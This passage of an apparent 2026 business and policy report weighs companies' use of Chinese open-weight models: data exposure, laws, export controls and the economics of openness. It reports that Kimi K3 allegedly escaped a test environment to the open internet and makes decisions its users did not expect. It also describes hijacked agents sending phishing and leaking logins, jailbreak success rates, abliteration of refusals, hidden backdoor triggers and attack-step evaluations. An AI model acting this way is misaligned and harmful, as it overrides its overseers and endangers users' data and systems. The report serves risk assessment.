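The order did not affect open-weight models such as GLM and Kimi, but a proprietary model can also serve as a backup if another is withdrawn. A company that uses Claude can adapt its prompts and tests to a second proprietary model in advance and have its router switch to that model when Claude fails. If the backup is an open-weight model, the company can also keep its own copy, which is an advantage as long as it has access to machines that can run it.

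## Will open-weight models stay safe to use, lawful and available?

A company can keep its data away from a Chinese developer by running the developer's model on machines it trusts, but this does not remove any weaknesses in the model itself. In late 2026, most private companies in the United States could lawfully use Chinese open-weight models. The supply of new Chinese models is less certain, because the American government is restricting the chips their developers train on, China has proposed controls on AI exports, and developers receive little of the money customers spend on their open models.

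### Where do the data go?

A company that buys Kimi or DeepSeek through the developer's own API sends the developer every prompt. Taboga names three Chinese laws, on intelligence, data security and cybersecurity, that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence wherever their servers are, so a Chinese developer that rents servers in Germany would still have to comply. Mistakes can also expose data. In 2026, an earlier version of Kimi disclosed a user's CV to an unrelated person.

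The weights themselves can't send anything to anyone. Running them on a trusted host or on the buyer's own machines therefore removes the first risk in the table, but not the others:

| Risk | Developer's own API | Trusted host | Buyer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the data | yes | no | no |
| Outsiders trick an agent | yes | yes | yes |
| Censorship learned in training | yes | yes | yes |
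| Missing safety filters | developer can add them | host can add them | buyer has to add them |
| Loss of access | yes | possible | unlikely for weights already downloaded |

A developer could also train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase. Running the model locally would not prevent this, and a test that didn't include the phrase would not reveal it. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 covered hijacking and refusals but not hidden triggers.

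### Hijacked agents

In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. An agent that can send messages may then pass on private files, even if the model runs on the company's own machines.

In September 2025, NIST reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated workplace, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and handed over login details.

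GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026. CAISI hid 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none worked. CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the American proprietary ones. This test covered only one attack goal and one hiding place, so it is weaker evidence than the first.

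CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so the results apply to local hosting. But it ran GLM-5.2 without added filters and tested the American models with their developers' extra filters switched on. A host that added good filters might therefore close some of the gap.

Suppose an agent faces 200 hijacking attempts a year and each success costs the company $10,000. A model that is hijacked in 0.5% of attempts costs the company $10,000 a year, and one that is 12 times as vulnerable costs it $120,000. The extra $110,000 could easily exceed what the company saves on tokens. If requiring a person to approve every payment and outgoing message stops nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the difference falls to $11,000. Limiting what an agent may do is therefore worthwhile with any model, especially a vulnerable one.

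Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. As Taboga notes, Moonshot acknowledges that Kimi K3 can be too proactive when instructions are ambiguous and can make decisions its user did not expect. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says in a letter to the US commerce secretary that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet (Khanna 2026). A company that gives K3 tools should block any network access K3 does not need for its task.

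### Weak refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In NIST's comparison, DeepSeek's most secure model of 2025 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests when a common jailbreak was used, compared with 8% for the American models.

Results for newer models are mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with jailbreaks. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building a working attack on browser software without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

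Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5, according to UK AISI and CAISI. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no defenders, so a real company would probably be harder to attack.

Anyone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals altogether, for example by editing the weights, a method called abliteration. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower limit on how easily people can misuse the model. This matters little to a firm that uses the model to sort emails. A company with a public chatbot has more reason to worry because some customers will try to make it produce something dangerous or embarrassing. The company will have to add and test its own filters.

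### Censorship

NIST found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The language of the question can make a large difference. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of the party's talking points when the questions were in Chinese, but only 7% when they were in English and very few when they were in Spanish or Arabic.

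When someone other than the developer runs a model, filters on the developer's website no longer apply, but any bias the model learned in training remains. Such a bias would hardly affect how the model handles a refund or writes code. It could distort a news summary, a school lesson or a report on Taiwan, particularly if the company using the model works in Chinese.

Buyers have less public evidence about newer models. Khanna's letter cites reports that CAISI has stopped publishing its censorship findings, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 has no section on censorship. Some Chinese evaluations exist, but they are hard to use. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, rated 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai and put nine of them in its medium-risk category. But most of CAICT's reported results are anonymous, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*,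 so a buyer can't tell which model had which fault.

### Who pays when something goes wrong?

If an agent leaks a customer's file, the customer will usually hold the company that deployed the agent responsible, whichever model the agent uses. The company may recover some of the loss from a proprietary developer or a host if the contract includes an indemnity. It can expect nothing from a developer that published the weights under the MIT licence, which excludes liability. A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines therefore bears most of the risk and may want insurance.

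In *AI Supply Chain and Security*, the law firm Freshfields expects that American defence contractors will have to certify that they do not use banned AI. A false certification could lead to a case under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses. Freshfields expects the requirement to cover subcontractors too, so a small software supplier may have to find out which model each of its tools uses.

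### What have governments banned?

Most bans so far apply to governments' own use of DeepSeek. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction for state administration that July, according to Taboga.

In the United States, the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year goes further. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text, which has three main parts:

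- The Pentagon must remove any AI developed by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, from its systems.
- Contractors may not use such AI to carry out a Pentagon contract.
- The Pentagon must consider similar guidance against other companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. If it issues such guidance, contractors have to follow it.

The ban depends on who developed the AI, so a contractor can't avoid it by running DeepSeek on American servers. The contractor may still use DeepSeek for other customers. The Pentagon can also grant exceptions, such as for research or essential missions. It is less clear whether the ban covers a model an American company built by fine-tuning DeepSeek's weights.

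In the act's text, the automatic ban covers only DeepSeek and High Flyer, but some summaries make it sound broader. Freshfields describes AI from any company based in China as "covered", and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* says the ban includes systems from the four countries. A contractor that uses Kimi or GLM should check whether the Pentagon has issued guidance, and a cautious one may prefer to avoid both models.

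The No Adversarial AI Act would bar federal agencies from buying or using AI from foreign adversaries, with some exceptions. It would not prohibit private use. Congress had not passed it by August 2026.

### American action on distillation

In February, Anthropic accused Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges to distill Claude (train their own models on its answers). It attributed about a fifth of the exchanges to Moonshot.

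The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum, which the national security think tank CNAS (2026) cites as NSTM-4. It directs federal departments to share intelligence with American laboratories, to help them improve their defences, and to look for ways to hold foreign companies accountable. The memorandum is a non-binding policy statement and announced no penalties, according to The Next Web (2026). A bill against the theft of AI models had reached Congress a week earlier.

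In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions and Entity List designations for large-scale distillation (Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026)). The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. By mid-October, the government had not listed any Chinese developer for distillation (Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026)). Diplomacy seems to be one reason for the delay. TechRadar cites a Reuters report that the White House held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies before President Trump's visit to Beijing.

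After a listing, companies would still have the weights they had already downloaded, but Axios expects a listing to cut off American access in practice. Sanctions could forbid Americans to pay or deal with a developer at all. The effect might then depend on the model's licence. A host can run GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence without a contract with Z.ai, but a large host needs a signed agreement with Moonshot to sell access to Kimi K3. If sanctions made that agreement illegal, the host might have to withdraw K3 while still offering GLM-5.2.

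Proprietary laboratories are already acting against distillation without waiting for the government. Zhou describes how Anthropic stopped customers from editing the record of a model's earlier reasoning, a technique distillers had used to extract more of that reasoning. Such defences will probably miss some cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, another think tank, told PBS that it would be very hard to pick out distillation from the huge volume of legitimate requests.

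### Chips and export controls

Chinese laboratories have used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

The rule threatens the supply of new models more than the use of existing ones. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays in models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5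 to the new rules and the laboratories' defences against distillation.

Slower releases would leave buyers further behind. Suppose each new open-weight model starts four months behind the proprietary leaders. With a release every six months, the lag grows to ten months before the next model arrives and averages seven. With a release every twelve months, it grows to sixteen months and averages ten. Several developers releasing at different times would reduce the effect, but by less if the rule slows all of them.

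**China's own rules** could also reduce supply. On 16 October 2026, the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would control deploying restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' access to them through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offer simplified licensing for open-source exports.

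Under that draft, a company could keep using the weights it has. But a developer might need a licence to publish its next model, and officials could refuse it even under a simplified procedure. The commerce ministry says most AI technology will remain freely exportable. Until a final list takes effect, developers have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

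### Should governments restrict Chinese open-weight models?

Supporters of restrictions worry mainly about what Chinese laboratories gain from American ones. CNAS argues that each generation of American models that Chinese laboratories distil gives China a lasting advantage, and that this will matter more as AI begins to speed up AI research. MiniMax, for example, says one of its models helped with its own training. An article on the law and security site Just Security argues that technical defences have not changed the Chinese laboratories' incentives, so the US government should impose sanctions and Entity List designations.

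Another argument, based on safety, is that once a developer publishes a model that can attack computer networks, nobody can recall it or restore its refusals if someone removes them. This argument also applies to American open-weight models.

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia and a large group of other technology companies, including most American AI laboratories, published a letter defending open weights. They argued that open weights make models easier to adapt, strengthen competition, and help customers avoid lock-in and keep control of the knowledge they build (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*). Many of the signatories have a financial interest, since cloud companies and Nvidia earn money when customers run open models, but their argument about competition is sound. For instance, competition from Chinese rivals probably contributed to OpenAI's earlier price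 cuts.

A ban on using Chinese weights would also be a poor punishment for distillation. DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models, so hosts would lose most of the revenue. The ban would not stop anyone from sending prompts to Claude from China. It might still hurt Chinese developers by reducing the number of outsiders who build on their models.

Taboga recommends treating a Chinese company's remote service differently from weights that run on domestic machines, and sensitive uses differently from ordinary commercial ones, which fits the security evidence. A rule against sending medical records to a Chinese API addresses a clear risk, but banning companies from using GLM on an American server to sort refund requests would raise costs for little benefit. A broader ban is easier to justify for defence work, where a hidden fault could do much more harm.

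### Why do companies give models away?

A developer that publishes weights lets competitors sell its product, so it needs some other benefit. The main ones are:

- **Hosting.** Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and charges customers who run them on its cloud. Not all customers will choose Alibaba, but those who do also pay for storage and other services.
- **Chips.** Nvidia's Nemotron models give companies more reason to buy Nvidia hardware, whoever runs the models.
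- **Other products.** Tencent earns money from games and advertising, and Xiaomi from phones. A good model can improve those products even if others use it free.
- **Developers.** Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements and then to more use. Hugging Face had over 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March 2026 and, according to Xu and colleagues, more than 150,000 by August.
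- **Weaker rivals.** A free model makes it harder for competitors to charge high prices for a similar one. This suits a company that makes its money elsewhere.

Companies with other products can afford this more easily than companies that only sell models. Taboga reports that within two days of Kimi K3's release in July, Z.ai lost 35% of its value and MiniMax 17%, while Alibaba and Tencent lost about 1% and Xiaomi gained 4%. Other news also moved markets that week, but investors seem to have viewed K3 as a threat mainly to companies that depend on selling access to models.

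Those companies rely heavily on investors. CAISI put Z.ai's market value in July at $65 billion, over 600 times its 2025 revenue of $105 million. Moonshot was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $30 billion, or 100 times its annual revenue. Investors who pay such prices expect enormous growth, and if they lose confidence, the companies may have to charge for their weights or stop publishing them. Chinese laboratories also get public support through state-guided investment funds, public computing centres and computing vouchers.

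### How much do developers gain from openness?

In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half its cost. They studied 95 models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team and OpenAI, using data from July 2023 to October 2025. They scored each model's openness by its weights, licence, training data, architecture, and how freely others could fine-tune and run it. They measured each model's popularity by the number of new models developers built on it.

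They assume that a company keeps making its model more open until the cost of a little more openness equals the benefit:

cost of more openness = short-term gain + long-term gain

In the short term, a company that makes its model more open gains users, some of whom may buy related services. In the long term, what it learns from those users improves its next model and attracts still more users. If a little more openness costs $100 and soon brings in less than $50, the company must expect to earn the rest later.

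Jamison and Yu found some evidence for this long-term effect. Having a hundred more developers building on a model was associated with a rise of 0.05 in the quality of the next one, on a scale from 0 to 1 where the median model scored 0.17. This effect is large but only weakly statistically significant. Among the four main owners, only Alibaba, which owns Qwen, had a short-term gain clearly above zero, which makes sense because it has a large cloud business.

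The "less than half" figure depends heavily on assumptions. Jamison and Yu could not observe the cost of openness, so they chose a cost that made their model match companies' actual decisions. They then counted whatever short-term gains did not explain as expected future gains. They assumed in their first step that each additional user was worth 2.5 units but estimated 0.03 in their second, and repeating the steps to reconcile the two did not give a stable answer. The study shows what companies would have to expect if their choices were rational, but those gains may not arrive. It also leaves out Moonshot and Z.ai, which now publish two of the strongest open-weight models.

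In the same study, more openness attracted developers to most models, but the effect shrank as quality rose and disappeared at a quality score of about 0.43. One likely reason is that few developers can run a very large model themselves. This is a warning for buyers who want the best open models, because a company with an excellent model gains less from openness and could earn more by selling access. Kimi K3's restrictive licence fits this pattern, as does Meta's decision in April 2026 to release Muse Spark without downloadable weights after years of publishing Llama's.

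In a theoretical study by Xu and colleagues, a developer that expects a competitor decides how open to make its model. Customers learn how to work with the model, which makes them less likely to leave, but openness also makes a rival's model easier to adopt. If customers learn little, the developer opens everything and charges a high fee while it can. If they learn more, it restricts openness to keep them. If they learn a great deal, it can lower the fee and become more open again, because few will leave. The study doesn't test this with data, but it suggests that even a developer that has published every model so far may change its policy as its market position changes.

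### American and European alternatives

A buyer who can't use Chinese models has fewer good choices, though the performance gap is mostly due to one model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. In November 2026, the American Inkling 2 Small was far behind Kimi on Artificial Analysis' index but almost level with GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An American model may therefore do about as well on work that GLM can do, but a company that avoids Chinese models would probably choose a proprietary model for the hardest work.

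The gap existed a year earlier too. In CAISI's November 2025 tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss solved 43% of a set of coding problems and Kimi K2 Thinking solved 56%. Yet K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as gpt-oss had in its own. Downloads are poor evidence of use. Also, gpt-oss is much smaller and runs on ordinary graphics cards, which many developers may have valued more than a higher score.

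Nvidia publishes training data and methods for some Nemotron models, as well as the weights. This makes it easier to check those models for bias or hidden faults, which is difficult with GLM or Kimi. The main large model in Europe is Mistral Large 4, which only Mistral sells.

American and European developers also need a reason to keep publishing open-weight models. Nvidia's reason is probably the most durable, because it profits whenever companies run more models on its chips. OpenAI and Google publish smaller models while keeping their best ones private, and they could stop if the smaller models took customers from their paid services.

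### How far does the comparison with Linux go?

Companies feared in the 1990s that free software would destroy the market for paid software. Taboga compares that period with the present and gives four reasons why both kinds survived:

1. They often had different users. Free software suited organisations with engineers who wanted to inspect and change it, while others wanted a finished product with support.
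2. Sellers of paid software moved into services such as security, managed databases and consulting.
3. Free software made new products cheaper to build, so demand for the whole industry grew.
4. Large companies adopted free software themselves. Microsoft went from fighting Linux to selling it on its cloud.

If AI follows the same pattern, open-weight and proprietary models will both survive, and more of the profit will go to companies that sell hosting, support and finished products. The evidence so far is consistent with this. Traffic to the four American laboratories' proprietary models on OpenRouter grew almost fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026, though their share fell. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. In the earlier period, however, some companies lost badly because their main product was the part that became free.

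The comparison is weaker when it comes to who will make the next model. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can correct it, and everyone gets the correction. People who use Kimi can fine-tune their own copies and publish data or reports of failures, but Jamison and Yu point out that such contributions mostly help the developer's next model. Someone still has to pay to train that model.

The cost of a model is also harder to share than the cost of software. Fifty companies can maintain a large software project for $15 million a year if each lends two engineers who earn $150,000. That is less than a tenth of the estimated $170 million in computing for Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model. The $15 million would cover the disputed $5.9 million that DeepSeek reported for R1 and its base model. A group of companies could probably pay for small, specialised models this way. A frontier model would need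 much larger contributions, repeated for each new generation.

If Linux's largest sponsor left, the other contributors could keep developing it from the same code. Companies could keep running and fine-tuning Kimi K3.1 Pro if Moonshot stopped publishing weights, but they would have to train any successor themselves. A firm that sorts emails might be happy with the old model for years, while a company that sells a coding agent would probably need a new supplier within months.
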